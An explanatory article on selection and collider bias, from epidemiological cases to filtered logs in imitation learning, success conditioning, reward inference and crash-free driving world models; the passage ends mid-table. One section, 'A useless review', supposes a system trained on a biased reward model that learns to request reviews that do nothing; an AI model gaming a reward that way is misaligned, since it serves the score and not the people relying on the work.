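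Researchers can measure the bias directly when they have data on the whole population. *Investigation of potential collider bias* (Zhang, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) followed 3.7 million Danes to see whether long-term exposure to air pollution raised the risk of dying from COVID-19. For a modest increase in fine particles, the hazard ratio was 1.23 (1.04 to 1.44) in the whole population. It was only 1.08 among the 138,742 people with a positive test and 1.04 among the 11,270 hospital patients, so a study of patients alone would have found little or no effect.

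Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to collider bias, but some of it probably has another cause. If pollution makes people more likely to catch the virus, that adds to deaths in the whole population but not to the death rate among people who already have it, so the estimates would differ even without collider bias. Weighting the patients to resemble the population brought the estimates for fine particles closer to the population figure, but it pushed the nitrogen dioxide estimate for infected people past that figure.

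Volunteering can distort a dataset before anyone is tested. UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records of the invited population. Among the volunteers, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census, although the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average. All 21 associations the researchers checked differed between the two sources.

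Some associations changed sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. Among the volunteers, they were about half a percentage point less likely, perhaps because older people in poor health rarely travelled to an assessment centre. Because the study had almost half a million participants, the confidence interval around this misleading result was very narrow.

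Genetic data provide an unusually clear sign of selection. According to *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, variants on the non-sex chromosomes are associated with a person's sex in UK Biobank and in the customer data of the testing company 23andMe. No known biological mechanism could cause this, and the association is absent from datasets that people join more passively. It probably arises because some variants affect willingness to take part differently in men and women. Selection seems to distort most genetic results less than it distorts the association between age and health. When *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* reweighted the volunteers for 19 traits, the estimated effects mostly changed in size but not direction.

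### How large the bias can be

Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, explain a way to calculate the largest possible bias, which Smith and VanderWeele derived. It applies when an exposure affects selection and a hidden cause affects both selection and the outcome, as in the birth-weight example. The observed risk ratio can exceed the true one by at most a factor of

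[a × b / (a + b − 1)] × [c × d / (c + d − 1)].

Among exposed people, the hidden cause multiplies the risk of the outcome by a and the chance of selection by b. Among unexposed people, it multiplies them by c and d. The limit on the bias is 1.27 if all four numbers are 1.5, 1.78 if all are 2, and 5.2 if all are 4. If the hidden cause has no effect on selection (b = d = 1) or on the outcome (a = c = 1), the limit is 1 and there is no bias.

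The same limits apply to biases that make a risk ratio too low. For a harmless exposure to show a ratio of 0.7, the bias would have to be 1/0.7, or 1.43. A hidden cause with effects of 1.5 could not produce that much bias, but one with effects of 2 might. The actual bias is often well below the limit, especially if the hidden cause is rare. It also tends to be small when the exposure and the outcome are each linked to selection only through another variable. According to work by Flanders and Ye, cited by Banack and colleagues, the bias in such cases is usually under 5% but rises to between 10 and 25% when the variables are very common or interact.

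Strong selection can cause much larger bias. Griffith and colleagues modelled an early report that smokers seemed less likely to catch COVID-19, assuming that smokers made up 27% of the population but 5% of the sample. They set smoking to have no effect on infection and tried many combinations of the other selection effects. In 40% of these, smoking falsely appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection. Selection alone could therefore account for such a result, but the 40% is not the probability that the report was wrong, because it depends on which combinations the researchers tried.

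Sceptics object when researchers blame a collider without calculating how much bias it could cause. Much of the argument concerns the "obesity paradox", the finding that obese patients with heart failure, type 2 diabetes and some other diseases seem to live longer than thinner ones. The collider explanation is that thinner patients more often got the disease from something more dangerous, such as smoking. Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016) calculated the possible size of this bias in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*. According to a review, *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, they found the bias too small to explain the large differences in published studies. The review contrasts this result with work by Banack and Kaufman, who argue that selecting on disease makes confounding by smoking worse.

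Sperrin and colleagues list several other possible explanations. Severe illness can make people lose weight, doctors may diagnose obese people earlier, and body fat may help patients through periods when they eat little. The sceptics are right that we cannot use a diagram to choose among these, since it shows that a bias can exist but not how large it is. But their calculation does not settle the birth-weight dispute, because a severe birth defect may raise the risk of death far more than the factors that differ among heart patients.

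### Inclusion and classification in time

Immortal time bias and collider bias both arise when a later event determines how a person appears in the data. In the Ontario study of inhaled corticosteroids, the records included all the patients, but the analysts misclassified the patients' time. Berkson's hospital files leave out most of the town's residents, so they can mislead even if every detail in them is correct.

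This difference matters most when researchers try to correct the bias. Prescription dates were enough to correct the Saskatchewan analysis, but reanalysing a hospital's files cannot supply the missing data on people who stayed at home. Berkson, whom Sackett quotes, saw no ready way to correct the false correlation without acquiring "data which would themselves answer the primary question".

When a treatment has no effect, misclassified immortal time still makes it look beneficial, but selecting people on survival, as with the Nobel laureates who reached 75, does not. Collider bias can go in either direction, while misclassified immortal time nearly always favours the treated group.

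The two overlap when a study includes only people who have survived for a while. Gonçalves and Suzuki, in *Immortal time bias from selection*, imagine a randomised trial in severe infection whose analysis includes only patients who live for at least three days. Of every 100 patients on the treatment, 20 die in the first three days and another 32 by the end of the week. Of every 100 on placebo, 50 die early and another 32 later. The treatment therefore cuts deaths from 82% to 52%, or by 30 percentage points. Among the patients included in the analysis, deaths fall from 64% (32 of 50) to 40% (32 of 80), or by only 24 points.

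In this example, the treatment's benefit is 20 points for hardier patients, those who would have survived the first three days with or without it. The smaller figure doesn't measure that benefit either, because the treated group also includes people whom the treatment kept alive through those three days, so the analysts are comparing different kinds of patients.

### Questions to ask of a dataset

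Anyone using these records should ask what had to happen for each one to exist, and which of the variables under study affected that. A COVID-19 test result in UK Biobank, for instance, exists because someone lived near an assessment centre, accepted an invitation that most people ignored, and later got a test when tests were scarce. Someone using these results to study smoking and infection should ask whether either one affected any of those steps.

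If only smoking or only infection affected selection into the sample, directly or through other variables, the fraction in Berkson's rule is 1 and selection does not bias the odds ratio, although the percentage of smokers or of infected people may still be wrong. If both affected selection, the next step is to estimate how strongly, first by comparing the sample with a census or a random survey. A sample with 5% smokers from a population with 27% is a clear sign of selection. A close match does not rule out bias, as Griffith and colleagues point out, because selection may depend on something that nobody measured or on a combination of traits that simple averages do not reveal.

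## What filtering does to an inferred objective, in theory

A log that keeps only successful runs resembles Berkson's hospital records, because what people did affects whether their records are included. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the distortion for a log of actions.

Let the state, s, be everything that matters about the current situation, and let a be an action that someone can take in it. A policy, π(a|s), is the probability of each action in each state. If a collector keeps only the runs that ended in success, the share of action a in the kept records of state s is

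π_kept(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(success|s,a) / P(success|s).

Here P(success|s,a) is the chance that a run succeeds after someone takes action a in state s and then continues as people in the log usually do. P(success|s) is the average of these chances over the actions people take in s. Filtering raises an action's share if the action succeeds more often than average and lowers it if the action succeeds less often.

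The distortion depends on how much success rates differ between actions, not on how many records the collector discards. If every action succeeds 1% of the time, the filter removes 99% of the records but leaves each action's share of the data unchanged. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, the filter removes far fewer records but multiplies the ratio of the first action's records to the second's by 1.8.

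The formula assumes that success depends on the past only through the current state. If two drivers reach the same junction and one is exhausted, the state has to include exhaustion. Otherwise P(success|s,a) averages over different kinds of driver and may not apply to any one of them, or to a system that copies them.

### From action shares to inferred values

To infer an objective from these shares, a researcher needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the softmax rule,

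π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Q(s,a) is the value to the person of taking action a and everything that follows from it, and β measures how consistently people choose the better action. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula with different ideas of where the randomness comes from. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them but consider things that the researcher can't see. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the randomness as part of the behaviour itself.

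Putting the softmax rule into the filtering formula gives

π_kept(a|s) ∝ exp(β × [Q(s,a) + (1/β) × log P(success|s,a)]).

A learner that doesn't correct for the filter therefore infers values that are off by (1/β) × log P(success|s,a), plus a constant shared by all actions in that state. If two actions succeed 90% and 50% of the time, the false difference in value between them is ln(1.8)/β. That is 0.06 if β is 10 and 5.9 if β is 0.1, so the error is larger when people's choices are noisier. If people already avoided the second action because it often fails, their Q values include that risk, and the learner counts it twice.

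The error takes a simple form when each action has only one possible result. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that the probability of each complete run is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Deleting the failed runs has the same effect as adding an infinite penalty for failure to the reward, because both remove those runs and leave the proportions among the others unchanged. The remaining records therefore look the same whether people sometimes accept failure or would do anything to avoid it. For example, some couriers may turn back at a flooded road while others drive through. If their company keeps records of only the completed deliveries, those records will fit a courier who never turns back, whatever the danger.

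### Why risk looks smaller

The filter also changes what seems to happen after each action. If s′ is the next state, then among the kept runs

P(s′|s,a,success) = P(s′|s,a) × P(success|s′) / P(success|s,a).

Suppose 10% of cars taking an icy bend at speed skid, 30% of those recover, and every car that doesn't skid gets through safely. If the log keeps only safe runs, it records 93 of every 100 such cars, three of which skidded. Skids then appear to happen about 3% of the time instead of 10%, and all of them appear to end safely. The log also overrepresents runs that began on a dry road, since those were more likely to succeed.

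Levine analyses a closely related case, in which a researcher works out the best actions by assuming that a run went well and asking which actions were probably taken. The assumption acts like a filter that keeps each run with a probability equal to the exponential of its total reward (with rewards of zero or less). In place of the ordinary value of an action,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)],

the calculation gives

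Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states.

The second formula gives too much weight to good luck, so a system that plans with it behaves as if it could partly choose which outcome it gets. Suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10, while a safe action always leads to a state worth −1. If neither action has an immediate reward, their ordinary values are −5 and −1, so the safe action is better. Under the second formula, the safe action is still worth −1, but the gamble is worth log(0.5 + 0.5 × e^−10), or about −0.69, so the formula ranks the gamble higher.

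Levine corrects the bias towards favourable outcomes by fixing the starting conditions and transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the actions vary, which restores the ordinary formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same bias and correction. But a developer needs to know the true probabilities to apply the correction, and a log of successes doesn't contain them.

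### A shortcut and a standard route

An example shows how these errors combine. Drivers make 1,000 drives, 500 by a shortcut and 500 by the standard route. Half of the drivers on each route are skilled.

| | Drives | Success rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, skilled | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Shortcut, unskilled | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Standard route, skilled | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Standard route, unskilled | 250 | 90% | 225 |
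| All drives | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |

The kept data contain 250 shortcuts and 450 standard drives. With β = 1, a learner infers that drivers value the standard route more by ln(450/250) = ln 1.8, or about 0.59, although they chose the two equally often. The data contain no failed shortcuts, although half of the shortcuts failed. And 80% of the kept shortcut-takers are skilled, compared with 50% of the drivers on the standard route, because success is a collider:

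shortcut → success ← skill

The records include too few trips that use the shortcut, so it looks unpopular. They also leave out failures and include too many skilled drivers, so the shortcut looks safe and easy. Which error matters most depends on how the developer uses the records.

A system that imitates the kept drives takes the shortcut 36% of the time instead of 50%. If it drives about as well as the average person in the original data, its success rate is about 76%, compared with 70% in that data. A system that plans its own route may do much worse. If it learns from the kept drives what happens on each route, it will predict that both always succeed. It will then always take the shortcut if that saves even a minute, and its success rate will fall to 50%, or to 20% if it drives like an unskilled person.

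Inverse reinforcement learning can get the drivers' motives backwards. They may have been indifferent between the routes because the time saved by the shortcut made up for its extra risk. A learner that assumes neither route ever fails can't explain their behaviour by risk. The shortcut seems faster and just as safe, yet fewer people take it, so the learner infers that drivers dislike saving time.

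Recording each driver's skill would not be enough to prevent this. Among skilled drivers, the kept data contain 200 shortcuts and 225 standard drives, a false preference of 0.12. Among unskilled drivers, they contain 50 shortcuts and 225 standard drives, a false preference of 1.50. Leaving skill out also violates an assumption of the economists' version of the softmax model. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the model assumes that factors the researcher can't see may affect what people choose but not what happens next, and a driver's skill affects what happens next.

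In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied the reverse of this problem, in which people have wrong beliefs about the effects of their actions and the learner assumes those beliefs are right. In a simulation, a standard method could not recover the true reward under that assumption, but it could once the researchers had estimated the people's beliefs by observing them on tasks with known rewards. One such task was often not enough, because a person's behaviour on a single task can be explained by supposing that they always expect the best possible result. Choices alone don't separate what people want from what they expect, so a learner that infers their expectations from a log of successes is likely to get their wants wrong too.

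### A useless review

The same reasoning applies to immortal time. Suppose 1,000 coding sessions each need four hours to complete, and 20% of the sessions still running fail every hour. After two hours, 640 are left, and a random half of them get a review that has no effect.

About 205 of the 320 reviewed sessions (64%) reach the four-hour mark, compared with about 205 of the 680 unreviewed sessions (30%). The rates differ because 360 of the unreviewed sessions failed before anyone could have reviewed them. Among sessions still running at two hours, 64% reach the four-hour mark with or without a review.

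A developer might train a reward model to predict from a summary of each session whether it was completed. The model would learn to give higher scores to sessions with a review, and a system trained to score well would learn to ask for reviews that do nothing. Even a harmful review could look good. If reviewed sessions failed at 30% an hour instead of 20%, 49% of them would be completed, still far above 30%. Holding the useless review later also makes it look better:

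| Time of review | Completed with review | Completed without |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 51% | 34% |
| Two hours | 64% | 30% |
| Three hours | 80% | 28% |

The mistake comes from the choice of state. If the state is "a session that has begun", a review partly indicates that the session has already lasted two hours. If the state is "a session still running after two hours", reviewed and unreviewed sessions have the same chance of success, so by the filtering formula the share of reviews stays at one half. A system that imitates successful sessions hour by hour, and is given how long each has been running, therefore gets no false signal about the review. A system given only summaries of the completed sessions does, because half of those sessions had a review, compared with 32% of all sessions.

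Comparing sessions at two hours works here because all reviews happen then and are assigned at random. If reviewers instead picked sessions that were going well, the comparison would still be biased in the review's favour, this time by confounding.

### Can imitating successes make a system worse?

Developers often filter for success on purpose. They may have a language model write many answers to a problem, keep the correct ones and train the model on those. More generally, training a system to imitate only successful runs is called success conditioning. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether it works.

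*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that success conditioning, which trains a new policy to imitate only the successful runs, can't lower the success rate. The proof assumes that every run either succeeds or fails, that the policy that produced the runs depends only on the state (which may include the run's whole history), and that success is possible from every state. It also assumes that the new policy exactly matches the share of each action among the successful runs, which in practice would take unlimited data and a perfect fit.

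For a single decision the proof takes one line. If p is the success rate of each action, and the averages are over the actions that people originally took, the new success rate is

mean(p²) / mean(p) = mean(p) + variance(p) / mean(p).

Variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. In the shortcut example the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, which gives a success rate of 0.7 + 0.04/0.7 = 0.757, the 76% found above. For longer runs, Russo shows that the relative improvement from any state is at least variance(p)/mean(p)² for the actions taken there. The same quantity measures how far the policy has moved, so a developer can estimate the gain from the size of the change without running the new policy.

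The gain may be tiny. In one of Russo's examples, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the original policy chooses between them at random. Success conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. Russo calls the method conservative because, when it fails, it hardly changes anything.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that a similar method can make performance worse, and can do so again each time it is repeated. They also assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, but their records come from attempts at several different tasks. The method labels each run with whatever it achieved, then trains a system to imitate, for each task, all the runs that achieved it, including runs that were attempts at a different task.

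Suppose half the drivers at a junction are going to the airport and half to the station. The signs are poor, so the north road takes people to the airport on 60% of trips and to the station on 40%. The south road takes them to the airport on 40% of trips and to the station on 60%. Airport-bound drivers take the north road 90% of the time, and station-bound drivers take the south road equally often. The airport-bound drivers reach the airport on 58% of their trips.

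Now a developer pools all the trips and keeps those that ended at the airport. The pool is evenly split between the two roads, so 60% of the kept trips used the north road. A system that copies them reaches the airport 52% of the time. That is better than the 50% it would get by copying the whole pool, but worse than the 58% of the drivers who were trying to get there. If the developer had applied the same filter to only the airport-bound drivers' trips, 93% of the kept trips would have used the north road, and the system's success rate would have been 58.6%.

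The two theorems are compatible because they make different comparisons. Eysenbach and colleagues get their negative result by comparing the system with the people who were attempting the task, whereas Russo compares it with whatever policy produced the records. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the method improves on the pooled policy, and that it works when all the data come from attempts at a single goal. Russo attributes earlier reports of failure to success criteria that don't match the real goal. That can't explain the airport example, where the criterion and the goal are identical and the method fails because the pooled data don't show what each driver wanted.

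The pooled case is often more realistic for logged human data, because people in the same log usually have different aims, which the log rarely records. Russo's guarantee still applies, but only relative to the average person in the log, who may not have been attempting the task.

According to Eysenbach and colleagues, pooling does no damage if different tasks involve different situations, and it may help if they call for similar actions. It does harm when people with different aims pass through the same situations and need to act differently there. The proposed correction divides the system's action probabilities by those of the whole pool and multiplies them by those of the people attempting the task. In the airport example, the correction again gives 93% for the north road, but it requires knowing where each driver was going. The median gain from the correction was only 3% on a standard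 set of tasks, but it was 149% on versions with an uneven mix of actions and 62% on versions with an uneven mix of goals.

### Hidden skill, luck and the wrong measure of success

Russo's assumptions also fail when the recorded state omits something, such as skill, that affects both people's choices and their results. If only skilled drivers take a shortcut, and 95% of them succeed, success conditioning will make a system take it more often. An unskilled system may then fail most of the time.

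Luck causes a different problem, because a system can copy the actions in successful runs but not the good luck that came with them. It will therefore meet bad situations more often than its training data suggest, and it will have had less training on them. Russo bounds the resulting loss in terms of how much more often some state appears in the successful runs than in the new policy's own runs. The problem arises for a car on ice but not for a language model writing text, because adding a word to a sentence always has the same immediate result.

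Finally, developers often have a score instead of a clear success or failure, and they keep the runs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold can help at first. In Russo's example, one of 100 options reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but swing between very high and very low scores. The reliable option scores above 0.7 on 99% of attempts and a typical volatile option does so on 37%, so a threshold of 0.7 strongly favours the better option. At a threshold of 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so the filter favours the volatile options.

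None of these results is about whether a learner has understood what people want. In the shortcut example, success conditioning raises the success rate to 76%, as Russo's theorem requires, but it also makes indifferent drivers appear to prefer the standard route. That may suit a developer who cares only about success, but it misleads one who wants to serve the drivers' preferences.

### Filtering again and again

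Developers can repeat the process by running the new policy, keeping its successes and training on those. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the success rate then rises towards that of the best policy that uses only actions found in the original one, which answers a question Russo had left open. They assume finitely many states and actions, exact knowledge of each action's value, and some chance of success from every state.

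In the shortcut example, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the standard route by 1.8, as long as the mix of skilled and unskilled drivers stays the same. After five rounds the odds are about 19 to 1, so the system takes the standard route on 95% of drives. With Russo's two nearly equal options, reaching 95% takes about 147 rounds. For single decisions, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. For longer tasks, their upper limit on the number of rounds grows much faster. They point out that standard planning methods need far fewer rounds, but those methods change the policy more abruptly.

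The false preference also grows with each round. After ten rounds, a learner that treated the system's choices as evidence of what drivers wanted would infer a difference in value of 10 × ln 1.8, or about 5.9, when the true difference was zero. Keeping only comparisons on which several annotators were unanimous exaggerates preferences in a similar way.

Filtering cannot add an action that is missing from the original records, because a zero share multiplied by any success rate is still zero. With limited data, filtering can also remove good actions by chance. If an action succeeds 60% of the time but people tried it only three times, there is a 6% chance that all three attempts failed and the filter removes it entirely. Brun and Sun's theorem rules out such accidents by assuming exact values, but Russo mentions that repeated filtering could stall on a poor policy.

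### Options that the person never had

To infer a preference from a choice, a learner needs the right set of alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study what happens when that set is wrong in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their example, a supermarket sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

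More data makes this worse. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the shopper values the dull packet one unit more than the flashy one, or the reverse. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives a 27% chance of buying the flashy packet under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. Each purchase of the flashy packet therefore multiplies the odds for the second hypothesis by e, or about 2.7, and ten purchases multiply them by about 22,000. If the robot's model accounted for the shopper having seen only one packet, these purchases would correctly leave the odds unchanged.

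*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 journeys by a driver who paid more attention to some kinds of object than to others. The researchers then fitted an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model, which assumes that the driver took everything into account. They even gave the model the true reward and had it estimate an extra reward to add. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

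A filter can produce the same error even when people considered all the options. Suppose 300 people cross a river, 100 each by bridge, ferry and tunnel, and a company keeps only trips with an unbroken satellite signal, which removes all the tunnel trips. A learner who assumes that tunnel trips would have been in the data sees that none of the 200 remaining people used the tunnel, and concludes that people hate it. Under the softmax rule, removing one option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. A learner who leaves the tunnel out of the list of options will therefore correctly infer that people are indifferent between the bridge and the ferry, and nothing about the tunnel.

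A success filter is harder to correct for because it usually removes only some of each option's records. Leaving the shortcut out of the list of options would discard the 250 successful drives, and leaving it in without a correction produces the false preference of ln 1.8. The correction is to subtract (1/β) × log P(success|s,a) from the inferred values, which requires knowing how often each option's records survive.

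Freedman and colleagues prove that a learner's mistakes about which options a person had cause no loss on average if two conditions hold. The person must make the same choice from the real options as from those the learner assumes, and each pairing of a real list of options with an assumed one must be as likely as the reverse pairing. Harmful mistakes in one direction then cancel helpful ones in the other. Filters break the second condition because they remove options from the records and never add any.

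The worst case is when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. Someone with only two bad routes may pick the slightly less dangerous one. If the learner assumes that several shorter, safer routes were available, it will infer that the person wanted a long and dangerous journey, when they wanted the opposite. This can happen only if the person never considered the best option and the person's list and the learner's list each contain an option that the other lacks. In the researchers' simulations, the average loss in such cases was 2.06, compared with at most 0.23 for other kinds of mistake, although the median loss was zero for every kind.

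Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of possible options, which makes this worst case less likely. This is reasonable if the person considered the best option. But the supermarket robot went wrong because its list was too long, so using a long list doesn't remove the need to find out what the shopper saw.

### What the discarded runs could have added

Poor performances can also help to identify an objective. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual statistical methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't what they should have done. They ask which rewards are possible instead of choosing a single one. If we know that someone performs within a certain distance of the best possible result, we can rule out any reward under which their behaviour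 would fall further short.

Data from each additional person can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that this can narrow the set to nearly the right one even if nobody performed close to perfectly, provided that people's behaviour varied enough. A filter that keeps only the best runs removes much of this variety. To use the method, a developer must state in advance how far from perfect each person might be. Setting this limit too high means that the person's records rule out very little, and setting it too low may rule out the true reward.

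## Experiments on learning from filtered demonstrations

A system that learns from a log containing only safe outcomes is likely to predict safe outcomes even when a crash is about to happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, from November 2026, tested this with video of real accidents. A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path, and generates a video of what would happen next. A planner can use these videos to choose between paths, but if the model never shows a crash, reckless and careful paths look equally safe.

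### Half a second before impact

The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, chose 100 dashcam recordings in which the car carrying the camera crashed. They started each prediction about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact. The models received the image at that moment and the car's actual path, but nothing about how other road users would move. People who did not know which model had produced each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

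Two existing models, Vista and GEM, rarely showed the collision from any of the four starting points. Even when started 0.5 seconds before the collision, Vista showed it in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%, compared with 86% for the researchers' own model. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 5 to 16%, 7 to 20% and 78 to 91%, so chance can't explain the gap. The difficulty of predicting far ahead can't explain it either, because the collision was only half a second away.

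The researchers trained their model on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 showed a crash. The researchers repeated clips that contained turns to balance the manoeuvres, after which crash clips made up 41% of the training samples.

Vista's and GEM's videos left out the crashes in several ways. Most often, the camera car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles never closed, or the scene froze. These two kinds of error accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In one recording, the car collided with a van crossing its path. In Vista's version the van vanished, and in GEM's the car stopped in time.

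Drivers in ordinary logs brake when a van crosses in front of them, so a model trained on those logs could well learn to add the braking itself. But a model may also leave a specified path because it follows paths poorly, and the researchers counted degraded videos and videos in which the scene froze as one category. Some of the missing crashes may therefore have causes other than the filter.

A model that always showed a crash would have scored 100% on this test, so the researchers also used clips without collisions. Their model showed a false collision in 8% of 50 such clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. No model exceeded 1% on 100 nuScenes clips. Their model had therefore not simply learned to associate the look of the accident footage with crashes.

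These clips showed ordinary driving, however, and close calls would be a harder test. Nearly all the dangerous events in the 100-Car Study ended without contact, and a useful model has to pick out the few that ended in a crash. When crashes are rare, even a low false-collision rate can produce many false alarms. If one situation in 1,000 led to a crash, a model that caught 86% of crashes with a 1% false-collision rate would show about 12 false crashes for every real one it caught.

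### The accident videos or the new training method?

The new model differs from Vista and GEM in how it was trained as well as in its data. The researchers gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users, so an error about a pedestrian counted for more than an error about the sky. They compared the model with a version trained without this weighting in 158 scenes where they prescribed how another vehicle or a pedestrian would move. The full model followed the prescribed movements more closely, especially those of pedestrians.

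That comparison measures control, not the ability to foresee a crash. The researchers don't report results for a version trained only on routine driving, which would isolate the effect of the accident videos. A complete design would train four versions, with and without the accident videos and with and without the extra weight, and test them all on the same 100 scenes. Without those results, the rise to 86% can be attributed only to all the changes together.

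Two other differences may have contributed. The new model had trained on thousands of clips from the collection that supplied the test scenes. The researchers also generated its videos with a setting that strengthens the influence of the specified path, and raised this setting from 1 to 9 over each clip. The corresponding settings for Vista and GEM were 2.5 and 1.5, although the three systems apply them slightly differently. Vista and GEM most often avoided a crash by leaving the path, so a stronger setting might have prevented some of their errors without any new data.

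The accident videos probably still explain most of the gap. Extra weight on other road users can hardly teach a model what a collision looks like if its training data contain no collisions. But these results don't show how many accident videos a model needs, or whether 41% is too many.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers then tested whether better predictions led to better choices. They took 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, in which two driving systems had proposed different paths. By the benchmark's own scoring, one path in each pair scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Vista and the new model each generated a video for both paths, and a common formula scored the videos:

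reward = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12.

If the car comes within half a metre of another road user, S is at most 0.5, and the sooner this happens, the lower S is. Otherwise, S is 1. T measures how long the car keeps at least a metre away from everyone, P measures progress, and C measures comfort. P is higher for moving forward if the model predicts a clear road, and for slowing down if it predicts trouble. An overoptimistic prediction therefore makes a dangerous path look safe and a cautious one look needlessly slow.

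The paths chosen with Vista's videos had an average benchmark score of 0.637, and those chosen with the new model's videos averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Guessing would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58, given the range of scores for the worse paths. That range also implies that Vista led to the better path in roughly 58 to 66% of the scenes and the new model in 77 to 82%.

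In six trials on a closed route in Wisconsin, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart in front of a human-driven van, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they chose five moments before the dummy began to cross and five during the crossing, and they counted the driver's action as correct.

| | Correct action | Vista | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Keep driving | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
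| During the crossing | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In one frame from a crossing, the formula gave Vista's videos 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, while it gave the new model's videos 0.06 for driving on and 0.98 for braking. The new model's three errors all came at the last moment before the dummy started to move, when the model selected braking slightly early.

The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only six drives, with the van approaching at about 2 to 4 metres per second. Neither model controlled the van. The new model took about 23 seconds to generate each video, which is far too long for real driving.

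### A person who considers only finished routes

In a simulation, an experimenter can decide exactly which options are missing, whereas the driving researchers had to work with whatever the cameras had recorded. Freedman and colleagues, whose supermarket example appeared earlier, did this in a gridworld, a simulated grid where some squares contain lava and one is the goal. The reward for a route depends on how much lava it crosses, whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. The robot knows the value of the goal but has to infer the values of lava and steps from a route that a simulated person demonstrates.

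The person considers only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like the place where a journey should end. In this gridworld, a route that ends elsewhere would avoid the lava. The person demonstrates the best route they considered, which is long and crosses lava. The robot assumes that the person also considered the lava-free route and rejected it. Because a route that misses the goal continues until time runs out, the robot can explain the person's choice by inferring that the penalty for lava is smaller than it really is, or that the penalty for each step is larger.

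The researchers measured the damage as regret, the difference in true reward between a robot that knows which routes the person considered and one that doesn't. The regret was 0.666, well above the average for every kind of mistake except the worst in their main experiments, where reaching the goal is worth 2. One extra route on the robot's list was enough to cause this regret. The mistake also left the robot less certain about the reward, which could be useful if it led the robot to ask for help.

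This result comes from one environment designed to show how such a mistake could arise, so 0.666 does not estimate the average loss. A completion filter works slightly differently. If people considered the lava-free route and took it, a log of finished journeys would omit them. The journeys in the log would come from people who cared more about reaching the goal, and a robot might wrongly conclude that everyone shared their priorities.

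### When a high score is mostly luck

A developer who wants good results can keep the bad runs and label every run with its return, which is its total reward. The developer trains a system to predict the action from the situation and the label, then gives it a high return as the label when using it. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) gave an early version of this method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reasoning that even a mediocre run is a perfect example of how to get the return it got.

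If the system learns perfectly, asking it for a return of 100 has the same effect as training it only on runs that scored 100. This method therefore has the same weakness as filtering when results depend on chance. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1% chance of earning 100 and another always earns 10. A system asked for 100 chooses the gamble, which earns 1 on average.

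Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) had shown this weakness a few months earlier in *You Can't Count on Luck*, using a gambling game, Connect Four and the number puzzle 2048. To fix it, they grouped similar runs and labeled each with its group's average return, so that one lucky run no longer looked like a good example to follow.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with two levers. The better lever pays out with probability 1 − p and the worse one with probability p, but the records contain the better lever only a fraction p of the time. If p is 0.1, 1,000 recorded pulls look like this on average:

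| | Pulls | Chance of winning | Winning pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lever | 100 | 90% | 90 |
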